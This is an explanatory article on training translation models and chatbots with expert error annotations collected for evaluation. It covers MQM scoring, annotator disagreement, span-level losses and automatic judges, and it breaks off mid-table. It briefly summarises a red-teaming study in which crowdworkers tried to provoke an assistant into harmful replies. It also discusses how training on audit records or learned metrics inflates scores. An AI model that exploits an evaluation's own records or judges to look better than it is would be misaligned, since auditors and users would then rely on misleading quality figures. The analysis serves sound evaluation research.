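# Training AI systems on expert error annotations collected to evaluate them

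## What expert error annotations are and why audits collect them

In expert error annotation, specialists record the errors in an AI system's output, usually with each error's location, type and severity. Translators do this for machine translation, programmers for code, and red-teamers (people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour) for chatbots. Organisations collect these annotations to measure a system's quality or safety. Some developers also train systems on them, which can improve the system but also make the measurement unreliable. The best evidence on both effects comes from translation, mostly from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Research groups and companies enter systems that all translate the same texts, and human annotators judge the results.

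### Scoring a translation error by error

One of the Chinese texts at WMT in 2022 contained a question that a human translator rendered as "May I ask what the status of the order is now?" A machine listed as Online-A produced "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the annotator's record, which lists two errors in the machine's version. "Please ask" is a major error in the category Accuracy/Mistranslation. The Chinese opens with a polite formula whose two characters literally mean "please" and "ask", and the machine translated them one by one, so the speaker seems to be telling somebody else to ask. "Situation" is a minor error in the category Style/Awkward, since a reader would understand it but find it a little off.

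An annotation under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) consists of entries like these, each with a span (the marked stretch of text), a category and a severity. European research projects developed MQM in the 2010s as a general framework that users could adapt. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for broad-coverage machine translation and had professional translators annotate the output of the best systems from WMT 2020. Annotators mark each error in a segment of one or more sentences as finely as they can, so that two mistranslated words get two marks. If a segment has more than five errors, they mark only the five worst. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, and minor if it is noticeable but not misleading. Annotators can log a personal preference as neutral, which doesn't affect the system's score.

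A segment's score is the sum of its error points, so higher is worse. A major error counts 5 points and a minor one 1, except that a minor punctuation error counts only 0.1. If a segment is too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors, the annotator marks all of it as a non-translation, for 25 points. A segment with one major error, two ordinary minor errors and one minor punctuation error scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and the question about the order scores 6. Freitag and colleagues average all annotators' scores for each segment, then average over segments to score the system.

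The MQM standard recommended a weight of 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. They gave punctuation errors a low weight because a program can easily correct quotation marks and spacing. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", still counts as an ordinary major error.

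MQM is slow, and it needs annotators who know the error categories. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a cheaper scheme called ESA. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major without assigning a category. Then, with their marks still visible, they score the segment from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 17 to a German sentence about transplanting vegetables in which the collards had become cabbages and the chard had become lard. MQM penalties also add up with length, so repeating a text with the same errors doubles its penalty. ESA's separate score avoids this problem.

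ESA is cheaper because it takes less time and its annotators earn less. In a test on English to German, the typical annotator needed a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, though people took breaks, so the timings are rough. The researchers also paid the MQM experts twice the hourly wage. On those figures, an ESA segment costs about a third as much. ESA seems to rank systems just as well. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's original MQM data, while a scheme with scores but no error marks did so for 69. However, ESA doesn't record the type of error. Kocmi and colleagues concede that a breakdown by type could help people improve their systems, but answer that ESA is mainly for evaluation and that diagnosis is secondary. The missing error types matter more to anyone who wants to train on the records.

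### Code review comments and red-team transcripts

A programmer who reviews a proposed change to a program attaches comments to particular lines, noting for example that a loop skips the last item or that a name is misleading. Such a comment has a location, usually a diagnosis, and often a suggested fix, so it closely resembles an MQM entry. But code review comments have no fixed severity scale. One reviewer may block a change over a fault that another mentions in passing, and there are no agreed weights, like MQM's 5 and 1, for combining comments on different changes into a score. A line without a comment may be sound, or the reviewer may have skimmed it.

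Red-team transcripts are less like the translator's record. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on language models at the AI company Anthropic. The attackers held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. After each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their success over the whole conversation from 0 to 4, but nobody marked which words in a reply were harmful.

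The conversations are also not a random sample. Attackers chose their own topics, and about 50 of the roughly 300 participants produced about 80% of the attacks. The share of successful attacks in such a collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply. The word "expert" also applies only loosely here. Other red teams recruit specialists, but these participants were crowdworkers, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise they had.

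WMT does not sample purely at random either. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers deliberately picked harder documents in several domains. But they followed a stated procedure and the annotators had no say in the selection, so a reader knows roughly what population of texts the scores apply to.

### Why trainers want these records

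Cost is one reason to reuse expert annotations. The MQM guidelines put it at about one US dollar per segment with three annotators, with wide variation, and a usable evaluation takes many segments. Freitag and colleagues estimated that coming close to the system ranking from their full data would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At WMT25, annotators for English to Italian made 7,740 annotations at an average of 101 seconds each, or more than 200 hours for one language pair under the cheap scheme. An organisation that has paid for such annotations will be reluctant to use them for only one ranking.

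The records also contain judgement that is hard to get elsewhere. For the official WMT 2020 English to German ratings, a mix of researchers and translators scored each segment, and a deliberately free human translation finished last of ten entries. Professionals using MQM ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less skilled raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A model trained on those raters' scores could learn the same preference.

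Expert annotations also record where the error is. From a score of 6 alone, nobody could tell whether "Please ask" or "order" was the problem. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) argues that automatic metrics have the same flaw, because users can't tell from a low score which part of the translation to correct and can't easily see why the metric itself went wrong. It also notes that most metrics built on MQM data keep only the final score and discard the spans and categories. A trainer who keeps them has several pieces of information per sentence instead of one, and can leave the good part of a bad translation alone.

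### How much annotators disagree

All of this assumes that the marks are right. At WMT25, the organisers had the annotators for each language pair score the same set of segments, then computed the correlation between their scores, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Even for English to Chinese, a common pair, it was 0.23. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

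The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) re-examined the Arabic data and found that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian. Annotators followed the instruction to give zero for the wrong language, and agreeing on those scores takes no fine judgement. The low figures probably deserve less weight too, because correlation depends on how much the translations differ in quality. The Maasai translations differed little, with the best system averaging 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6.

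Agreement is still discouraging by other measures. Almaghout and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and compares the scores themselves, whereas correlation only checks that they move together. Agreement fell below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions, in nearly all language pairs and domains at WMT25, though they doubt that this threshold is realistic for such a subjective task. They also compared the spans in MQM data from WMT23, on a scale where 0 means two annotators share no marks and 1 means every mark has a counterpart. Agreement was 0.51 when category and severity were ignored, 0.37 for mistranslations (the category of "Please ask"), and 0.19 for awkward style (the category of "situation").

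Disagreement between annotators does not show who is right, so it is more informative to have someone check the marks. After the official evaluation at WMT25, a translation researcher reviewed the marks for English to Serbian. Annotators had missed some words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked some entirely correct passages as errors. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task called for Cyrillic. Annotators had marked every word of some translations in the Latin alphabet as an error, but gave those translations scores ranging from 10 to 90. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents. The share of words marked as errors fell from 77% to 15% for one system that wrote mostly in Latin script, and from 19% to 8% for the human translation. For Claude, Anthropic's model, it rose from 9% to 15%. This is one person's opinion against that of four annotators from a paid crowd of bilingual speakers.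 But those four had agreed with one another at 0.57, better than in most of the language pairs, so decent agreement does not guarantee that the marks are correct.

Professional translators also make mistakes when they annotate errors, mostly by missing some. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) had professionals revise finished annotations. When they revised a colleague's marks, they deleted between a fifth and a quarter, changed about another 12%, and marked new errors equal to more than half the original number. When they revised their own earlier marks, they kept over 80% but still added 30% to 41% more. The researchers also inserted false major-error marks in a few documents. The revisers kept 13% of these in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, and one reviser kept 79%.

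Much of this is tolerable in an evaluation, because random slips largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of segments. They may also do limited harm in training, which averages over many examples. But if annotators share a habit, such as penalizing a script or overlooking the same subtle errors, a model can learn it. Going by the evidence of Riley and colleagues, a trainer who treats unmarked text as correct will teach the model many errors.

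### What training does to an audit

An audit is an evaluation meant to tell other people how good or safe a system is. The auditor cannot test every text that users might submit, so she takes a sample and reports the average. That average is a fair estimate of performance on everything else as long as the system was not fitted to the sample. The WMT25 organisers therefore looked for source texts from the preceding months and commissioned new translations of them, to minimise overlap with the systems' training data.

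Training on the audit's records removes that condition. Suppose a system averages 4 MQM points per segment, both on the auditor's thousand segments and in general use. After its developer trains it on the annotated errors, it averages 1 point on those segments and 3.8 on other text. If the auditor repeats the same test, she will report an improvement of 3 points, while users will see an improvement of only 0.2. The developer need not have cheated, and the system did get better, but the test no longer measures performance on new cases. A developer can reduce the problem by training the system on old records and having it tested on new texts, as long as nothing else connects the two.

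Such connections are easy to overlook because the records can be used to train a model either directly or indirectly. In direct reuse, the model itself learns from the annotations, for instance by making the words inside an error span less probable. In indirect reuse, a second model, called a judge, first learns from the annotations to predict the score a human would give. Its scores are then used to choose which outputs the first model should imitate or be rewarded for. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning from others' mistakes* that, before their own experiments, MQM data had been used to train learned metrics, as such judges are known in translation, but never to train a translation model directly. In the Anthropic study, the attackers' choices between two replies were also reused indirectly, through a model that scored replies for harmlessness.

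Anyone with access to the training data can check for direct reuse fairly easily by searching for the annotated segments. With indirect reuse, a developer can truthfully say that the model was never trained on an annotated segment, even though the annotators' preferences shaped everything it learned from the judge. The same judge, or a closely related one, may then score the finished system. Kocmi and colleagues report that this happened at WMT25, where some entrants had used learned metrics in training and received artificially high automatic scores.

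## Training a translation model directly on marked errors

A translation model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a small set of examples, usually by raising the probability of every token in them. This works if the examples are good translations, but fine-tuning this way on "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" would make the model more likely to repeat the error "Please ask".

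Zhang and colleagues' method, Training with Annotations (TWA), penalises the model for tokens inside the error spans that annotators marked, trains it to imitate the tokens before the first error, and ignores the correct tokens after that error. In the sentence about the order, the first error begins at the first word, so the model has nothing to imitate. It learns only to avoid "Please ask" and, with a lighter penalty, "situation". If the only error had been in the last word, the model would have learned to imitate nearly the whole sentence.

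### Penalising the span as a whole

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For a token to be imitated, TWA uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to this token after reading the source and the preceding tokens. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the token and grows as p falls. An error span has a different loss:

−|w| log(1 − p_span)

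Here w is the weight of the error, which is 5 for a major one, and p_span is the probability that the model writes the entire span at that point, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the span's tokens. The loss is close to zero when p_span is near zero, and it climbs steeply as p_span approaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the word "disguise", made up of the tokens "dis" and "guise". Suppose an annotator has marked the word as a major error, and the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.5 and "guise" a probability of 0.9 after "dis". Then p_span is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the loss is −5 log(0.55), or about 3.0.

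Training lowers each token's logit in proportion to how fast the loss grows with it. For a token with probability p, that rate is

|w| × p_span / (1 − p_span) × (1 − p)

The first two factors are the same for the whole span, and their product is about 4.09 in the example. The last factor varies by token and is larger for tokens the model was less sure of. "Dis" gets a downward push of 4.09 × 0.5, or about 2.05, and "guise" gets 4.09 × 0.1, or about 0.41.

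The obvious alternative is to penalise each token separately, with the loss −|w| log(1 − p). The push is then |w| × p, which comes to 2.5 for "dis" and 4.5 for "guise". It should be larger for "dis", because the mistake was starting the word. Once "dis" was written, a high probability for "guise" was correct. A model trained to avoid "guise" there might write some other word beginning with "dis", or something that isn't a word.

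The formula has side effects that matter for anyone using old annotations. Within a marked span, it penalizes words more when the model was less certain of them, but uncertainty is only a rough guide to where the mistake is. If a span covers a harmless word that the model was unsure of and a wrong word that it was confident about, most of the penalty applies to the harmless word.

The length of the marked span matters even more. A single marked token with a probability of 0.8 gets a push of 4. In a span of 20 such tokens, p_span is only about 0.01, and so is the push on each token. Marking one wrong word therefore pushes each token hundreds of times harder than marking a long clause, although MQM deducts 5 points for either. The model would learn almost nothing from a translation so garbled that the annotator marked all of it. Annotators who are careless about where a span ends may do considerable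 harm to this kind of training, even if they have little effect on a score.

The formula also gives little weight to errors the model is already unlikely to make. If p_span is 0.001, for example, the push is negligible. The annotated outputs came from other systems, and many of their mistakes are presumably ones the model in training would rarely make.

In an older method, described in *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, mostly translation students, mark wrong words in German translations of TED talks, and then fine-tuned a translation model on the marks. Earlier simulations had given wrong words a weight of zero, so training skipped them. Kreutzer and colleagues found it better to give them a negative weight, such as −0.5, in the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The push against a marked word is then 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives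 that word, so the push grows as the word becomes less likely and is strongest for words the model already almost never writes. The method still improved the model, even though the annotators agreed poorly on what to mark (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20).

### Why the rest of the sentence is dropped

Ignoring correct words that follow an error wastes little training data, because a model learns each token as a continuation of everything before it. Imitating the words after "Please ask" would teach the model to continue a sentence that should never have started that way, and a model that has learned to avoid the error will seldom need to do that.

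Some of those words are also correct only because of the error. If a German translation has the wrong noun, a later pronoun may agree with that noun in gender, and an annotator will rightly leave the pronoun unmarked. The same pronoun could be wrong after the correct noun. TWA therefore takes no positive examples from after the first error, but it still penalises later error spans.

The words before the first marked error may also contain errors, because annotators miss many, as Riley and colleagues found. TWA trains the model to imitate any missed errors in this stretch, since it cannot distinguish them from good translation.

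### What the span losses gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two translation models, one for English to German and one for Chinese to English. Each model has 602 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained the models on WMT entries from 2020 and 2021 with their MQM annotations, about 28,000 outputs for German and 31,000 for Chinese, and tested them on texts from WMT 2023.

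They scored the results with MetricX, a learned metric that predicts MQM-style penalties from 0 to 25, so lower is better. For English to German, the model started at 4.203. Plain fine-tuning, which imitates the annotated outputs without using the marks, lowered the score to 3.573. This presumably helped because many WMT entries were better than the small model's own translations. Training on preference pairs, which compares whole translations, reached 3.792. TWA reached 2.944, twice the improvement of plain fine-tuning and three times that of preference pairs. Taken at face value, TWA's drop of 1.26 points is a little more than one minor error per segment. TWA's lead was smaller for Chinese to English.

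A simpler way to use the same records is to discard every output in which an annotator found an error and train on the rest. This requires only a yes or no for each output, not spans or severities. TWA also beat filtering, but its margin became small when Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the training data. A likely explanation is that the references already supply plenty of good text to imitate, so the good parts of faulty translations add little, and TWA's remaining advantage comes from penalizing errors. WMT commissions reference translations anyway, and for anyone else who has them, the case for span losses over a simple filter is weak.

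Zhang and colleagues compared the trained systems using only automatic metrics, and one of these, MetricX, had itself been trained on the 2020 and 2021 annotations. They collected human MQM ratings only to test an automatic annotator. The work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and neither its abstract nor the accompanying plain-language summary mentions human ratings of the trained models. The 2.944 figure is therefore not an estimate of what a professional translator would have found.

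### Why preference pairs got less out of the same marks

The preference method in this comparison was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other. To build pairs from MQM data, one takes two translations of the same source and calls the one with the lower penalty the winner. The loss is

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where r is a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become since training began, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two outputs.

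Suppose that a second translation of the question about the order has "May I ask" but keeps "order situation". It gets 1 error point against the first translation's 6, so it wins. DPO then treats all of its words as preferred, including "situation", which an annotator has marked as an error. In the losing translation, it pushes down the correct "order" along with the incorrect "Please ask". Some of this cancels out over thousands of pairs, but the model needs many comparisons to learn what the annotator had already marked. Standard DPO also ignores the size of the difference, so a win by 1 point counts the same as a win by 20. And it can't use a translation without a better or worse one to compare it with.

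Training on preferences can work much better when the two texts in a pair differ only where the fault is. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the parts of a language model's response that they liked or disliked and said why. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, from left to right. The texts before and after each rewrite formed a pair that differed in one place. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary rankings of two responses or on pairs made by rewriting the whole response. So the weakness of DPO in the translation experiment probably has less to do with preferences as such than with using pairs of translations by different systems, which differ nearly everywhere.

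### Old annotations and stronger models

An annotation describes one system's output, and developers soon replace that system. Zhang and colleagues' model could improve by imitating parts of the 2020 and 2021 entries because it was weak. A current large model already translates better than most of those entries, so imitating them would probably make it worse. The span penalty would also have less effect, because a strong model already gives the old errors a low probability.

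Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, encountered this problem in Amazon's translation service. They tested a remedy on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, about 200 times the size of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Their data were post-edits, or human corrections of machine translations, that Amazon had collected on earlier systems. GPT-OSS's translations were already better than the post-edits in most respects, partly because people who correct a text keep much of it. In the Hindi data, 55% of the post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's output than to GPT-OSS's, and 24% were closer to GPT-OSS's.

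The corrections were still better than the new model's output in a few respects. Amazon's Hindi style guide asks for conversational words, such as a Hindi spelling of the English "enter", but the new model tended to use formal vocabulary derived from Sanskrit. The researchers picked about 24,000 corrections that made the style more modern or fixed punctuation. They wanted the model to learn from the difference between the old output and its correction without copying either.

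The loss has three terms. The preference term tends to make both the model's original translation and the correction less probable, the original more so. Used alone, it could ruin the model, because it doesn't determine what should become more probable instead. The second term, the anchor, therefore adds a penalty whenever the model becomes less likely than before to produce its original translation. The third term compares the model's probabilities with its original ones at each token separately, so that small shifts at other tokens can't mask a large shift at one.

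The researchers counted the share of segments that passed all of seven quality checks, which cover such things as accuracy, fluency, terminology and company style. A language model from a different developer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the checking on 5,000 test segments. These are the changes for English to Hindi, in percentage points:

| Training method | Change in segments passing all checks |
|---|---|
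| Imitating the post-edits | +1.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level comparison | +0.5 |
| Downward preference term alone | +0.6 |
| Downward term and anchor | +7.4 |
| All three parts | +14.9 |

The figures support the claim that training a good model simply to imitate old corrections, or training it on them with DPO, yields almost no improvement. Dhaipule and colleagues go further and conclude that all three parts are necessary, which is a bit strong, since two of them together achieved half the gain.

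Professional translators then checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a 13.8-point improvement, close to the automatic figure. This is better evidence than Zhang and colleagues had, though for a different kind of record. Most of the gain was in style and fluency. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points according to the translators and 5.4 according to the automatic checker, mainly because the model left some minor stretches untranslated. For English to Turkish, with 10,000 unselected post-edits, the gain was 4.6 points, and no human checked it. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether the 14.9-point gain took the model from poor to middling or from good to excellent.

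The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with results that rest on automatic metrics, because training changed the Hindi translations in a way that professionals judged better and the metrics scored lower. The model with all three parts improved most on the quality checks but had the lowest scores on BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with its source and a reference. The references were post-edits with formal words, so the model lost points for the conversational words that the style guide required. The model that imitated post-edits gained 8.4 points of BLEU but hardly improved on the quality checks. The case is somewhat special, since WMT's references are fresh translations and not corrections of an old system's output.

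### Teaching a model to repair marked errors

Penalizing a marked error trains the model to avoid it but doesn't provide a better translation. Marks also can't capture every error. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators, for example, couldn't mark a missing word or wrong word order. Full corrections avoid both problems, but they took the annotators about five times as long as marking. The annotators also changed far more than they needed to when correcting, leaving only 0.3% of sentences unchanged, compared with the 26% they left unmarked in the marking task.

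Another option is to put the marks into the model's input and train it to write the correction. Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, did this with LLaMA-2, a general language model from Meta, in a version with 7 billion parameters. The model received a source sentence, a faulty translation and a note such as "There is a major mistranslation error at" followed by the span, and had to produce an improved translation. For each language pair they used between 13,000 and 22,000 examples from MQM data, plus 3,200 from another annotated collection, and tested on 1,000 WMT translations with one marked error each. They also trained a version that was told only to improve the translation. The COMET scores, on a scale where 1 is best, were as follows:

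| | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| No training, ten examples in the prompt | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Training without marks | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Training with marks, all three pairs together | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The marks clearly helped in training, improving results by 0.04 to 0.06 over a bare request to improve the text. Without training, adding the marks to the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to have needed training to use them. But ten examples in the prompt did as well as training for German and almost as well for Russian, so only the Chinese results justify the extra work of training.

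Ki and Carpuat also had three bilingual annotators rate each of 50 repaired translations per language pair on whether the new version was better and whether it had fixed the marked error. Most ratings for Chinese and German were favourable. For Russian, about 40 of the 150 ratings leaned towards disagreement, and some annotators explained that the new text was more precise but had lost nuances of the source. The annotators could see which version was the original and where its error was, which may have led them to rate the repair more favourably. Several remarked that the model had changed text well beyond the marked span to make the sentence flow better.

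That habit is a drawback when the translation is already fine. When the researchers had untrained LLaMA-2 models edit 200 translations in which WMT's annotators had found no error, the automatic scores fell slightly. A repair model also needs marks for every new translation, whereas a model trained with TWA translates without them. Human annotators supplied the marks in the experiment, and automatic marks are a poor substitute so far. The spans marked by the automatic tool xCOMET matched the human ones in only 33 of 200 German cases.

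A translator who is already working on a text can mark the errors herself. For *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), three professionals clicked on the wrong words in German translations of software texts. Their instructions were to mark only words they would change or delete when correcting the text. The researchers put these marks into prompts for large language models, which then attempted the correction.

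WMT itself has since begun reusing its evaluation data in this way. For a task on correcting translations, WMT (2025) offered participants development data consisting of about 130,000 outputs from its 2024 evaluation, with their human scores and error spans. It ranks entries by the quality of their corrections and by how little they change the original translations, which should discourage the free rewriting that Ki and Carpuat saw.

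Commercial developers have adopted the annotation format without the human annotators. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere whose training data includes repair exercises, in which a stronger language model corrects a draft written by an in-house system. Each exercise comes in two forms, one with the bare draft and one with the faulty spans tagged as minor or major. The tags follow the same scheme of spans and severities that human annotators use.

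With the strongest current models, error marks alone may add little. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, without any training, to mark errors in translations of e-commerce texts and suggest fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made only those fixes. For English to German, the COMET score rose from 86.39 to 89.93 on a scale of 0 to 100. When Opus did both jobs in one step, the score was 89.38, so dividing the work helped a little.

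But most of the gain came from the company's archive of approved translations, where the model that marked the errors could look up similar sentences in the full version. Without the archive, the German score rose only to 86.57. For Chinese, the marks and suggested fixes accounted for 1.10 of the 3.04 points gained. The test sentences came from the same archive, and COMET compares each translation with the archived one, so some of the gain from the look-up may come from matching the company's usual phrasing.

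## Turning annotations into an automatic judge that rewards the model

WMT's annotators marked up only the translations that the 2021 systems had entered. A model in training changes with every update, so its developer would need annotations of its current mistakes far faster than professionals could supply them. The usual solution is to train an automatic judge on the old annotations and have it rate the new translations.

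Once the judge exists, the translation model translates new source texts and the judge rates each translation. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated translations more probable and poorly rated ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. A judge that does quality estimation needs only the source and the translation, so the developer doesn't need reference translations.

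Unlike the old annotations, the judge's ratings apply to what the model has just written, so they cover the errors the model tends to make now. WMT, which runs a yearly contest for judges, encourages this use of annotations. It reminds entrants that labelled data from its earlier contests is available for training and tuning (WMT, 2026).

### Judges that give a score and judges that list errors

Google's MetricX gives each translation a single number. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built the 2025 version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, from Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, by replacing the part that writes text with one that outputs a number. They first trained it on scores from 0 to 100 that mostly non-expert raters had given WMT entries between 2015 and 2023. They then trained it on a mix of these scores and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023.

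The judge is trained on non-expert scores partly because they cover nearly 50 language pairs, while WMT has MQM annotations for only seven. For most pairs, then, it has learned from the kind of rater that Freitag and colleagues suspected of preferring literal translations. Real WMT entries also contain few examples of certain gross failures, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, so Juraska and colleagues add artificial examples to teach the judge to score these failures badly.

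COMET, an older family of metrics, also outputs one number. Its offshoot xCOMET adds a severity label for each token, showing which words it marks as errors. AutoMQM, which Fernandes and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model list errors with their severities and categories, much as an annotator would. Juraska and colleagues' GemSpanEval does the same. But a listed error such as "the" may match several places in the text. In the English to German data from WMT 2024, 21% of the marked spans were ambiguous in this way, so GemSpanEval also quotes neighbouring words until only one place matches.

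A list of errors is more useful than a score for building a reward, because it identifies which words the training algorithm should discourage. It is also much harder to produce accurately.

### How well judges find errors

Researchers usually compare a judge's marks with an annotator's using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of what the judge marked that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of what the annotator marked that the judge also marked.

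At WMT25 the figures were low. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, counted matching characters, with half credit for the wrong severity. GemSpanEval did best, with an average F1 of 13.47 over 16 language pairs, and the larger version of xCOMET got 12.61. For 14 of the pairs, WMT had a second set of human marks, which agreed with the first set at about 40 on average. (The paper prints 47.48, but its figures for the individual pairs don't average to that.)

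The gap between 13 and 40 overstates how consistent the human annotators were. Many translations into Egyptian Arabic, Serbian, Maasai and Bhojpuri (a language of India) were entirely wrong, which annotators easily agree on. Without these four languages, the averages fall to about 27 for the second human and 10 for GemSpanEval. For English to Japanese, the second human scored 12.04 and the best judge 10.10.

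Counting characters also gives a long span more weight than a short one, although MQM treats each as one error. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) proposes a fairer measure, which pairs each of the judge's spans with at most one human span, gives credit for the proportion that overlaps, and averages over spans. On the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM marks, the best judge by this measure was Qwen3 235B, a general language model that the researchers had only prompted. Its F1 was 22.37, with a precision of 17 and a recall of 31. A reward based on this judge's marks would penalise a lot of text that the annotators had not marked, though some of that text may contain errors they missed. WMT adopted the measure for its 2026 contest, with minor errors counting a quarter as much as major ones.

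Perrella and colleagues also suspect that some of the second marks at WMT25 came from the same person as the first. They therefore turned to older MQM data in which three different people had annotated every translation. They treated one person's marks as correct and scored the other two people and several prompted language models against them:

| F1 against one annotator | English to German, 2022 | English to Chinese, 2022 | English to German, 2023 | Chinese to English, 2023 |
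|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other two annotators | 43.6 and 41.3 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 39.8 and 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |

On this evidence, the best automatic judges are about as good as another professional on language pairs that include Chinese and clearly worse on English to German. The comparison may overstate the models' ability, since WMT's annotations are public and could have been in their training data. Almaghout and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap on the 2023 data, where the overlap between the language models' marks and human marks was 0.39 to 0.44, compared with 0.51 between humans. The humans hardly agreed on which translations had no errors (0.10).

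So a low F1 partly reflects the judge's errors and partly reflects differences in what annotators mark. Training on more annotations doesn't necessarily help with those differences. On WMT 2024's Japanese to Chinese data, Gemma 3 got a character F1 of 28.42 with no special training and 25.28 after Juraska and colleagues trained it on earlier MQM marks. They think this is because annotators' habits vary so much between years and languages. Even a version whose training data included the marks it was tested on reached only 37.09.

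Judges that give a single score have an easier task, but they are also unreliable on individual translations. Lavie and colleagues took pairs of translations of the same source and checked whether each judge ranked them in the same order as the annotators, allowing ties. MetricX-25 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, a control judge that never saw the source 49%, and chrF, a simple count of character sequences shared with a reference, 55%. The texts were unusually hard and the annotators' own rankings are noisy, but reinforcement learning depends on very similar comparisons to determine which of a model's attempts was better. Random mistakes will largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but the model will learn from a consistent mistake, such as a preference for literal wording.

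### From severities to rewards for single words

Suppose a judge gives a 40-word translation a poor score because of one wrong word. The score doesn't identify that word, so training makes all 40 less probable. Training can single out the wrong word only after the model has produced many variations, some with the word and some without. Researchers call this problem reward sparsity, and it gets worse as texts get longer.

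Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, addressed it by giving each token its own reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning with one score per sentence, training raises the quantity

R × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … )

where R is the reward for the whole translation and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. R multiplies every token equally. With token-level rewards, the quantity becomes

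R₁ log p₁ + R₂ log p₂ + …

so a wrong word can have a low multiplier while its neighbours keep high ones.

The rewards come from xCOMET's severity labels. A token in a correct stretch gets 8, one in a minor error 4, one in a major error 2, and one in a critical error 1. If xCOMET marked "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" as the human annotator did, "Please" and "ask" would get 2 each, "situation" 4, and everything else 8. Training can make wrong words less probable even though their rewards are positive, because Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Ramos and colleagues used, works with the advantage, which is roughly how much better a token turned out than expected. If the expected reward is about 7 and a token gets 2, its advantage is negative and it becomes less probable. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift any probability, which keeps training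 stable.

MQM already has a scale of penalties, and the obvious choice would have been to use it. Ramos and colleagues tried that and several other scales on English to French, with NLLB, a translation model of 1.3 billion parameters. The COMET scores were as follows (higher is better):

| Reward for a correct, minor, major and critical token | COMET |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 86.01 |
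| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.17 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (MQM penalties) | 85.97 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.87 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.90 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.20 |

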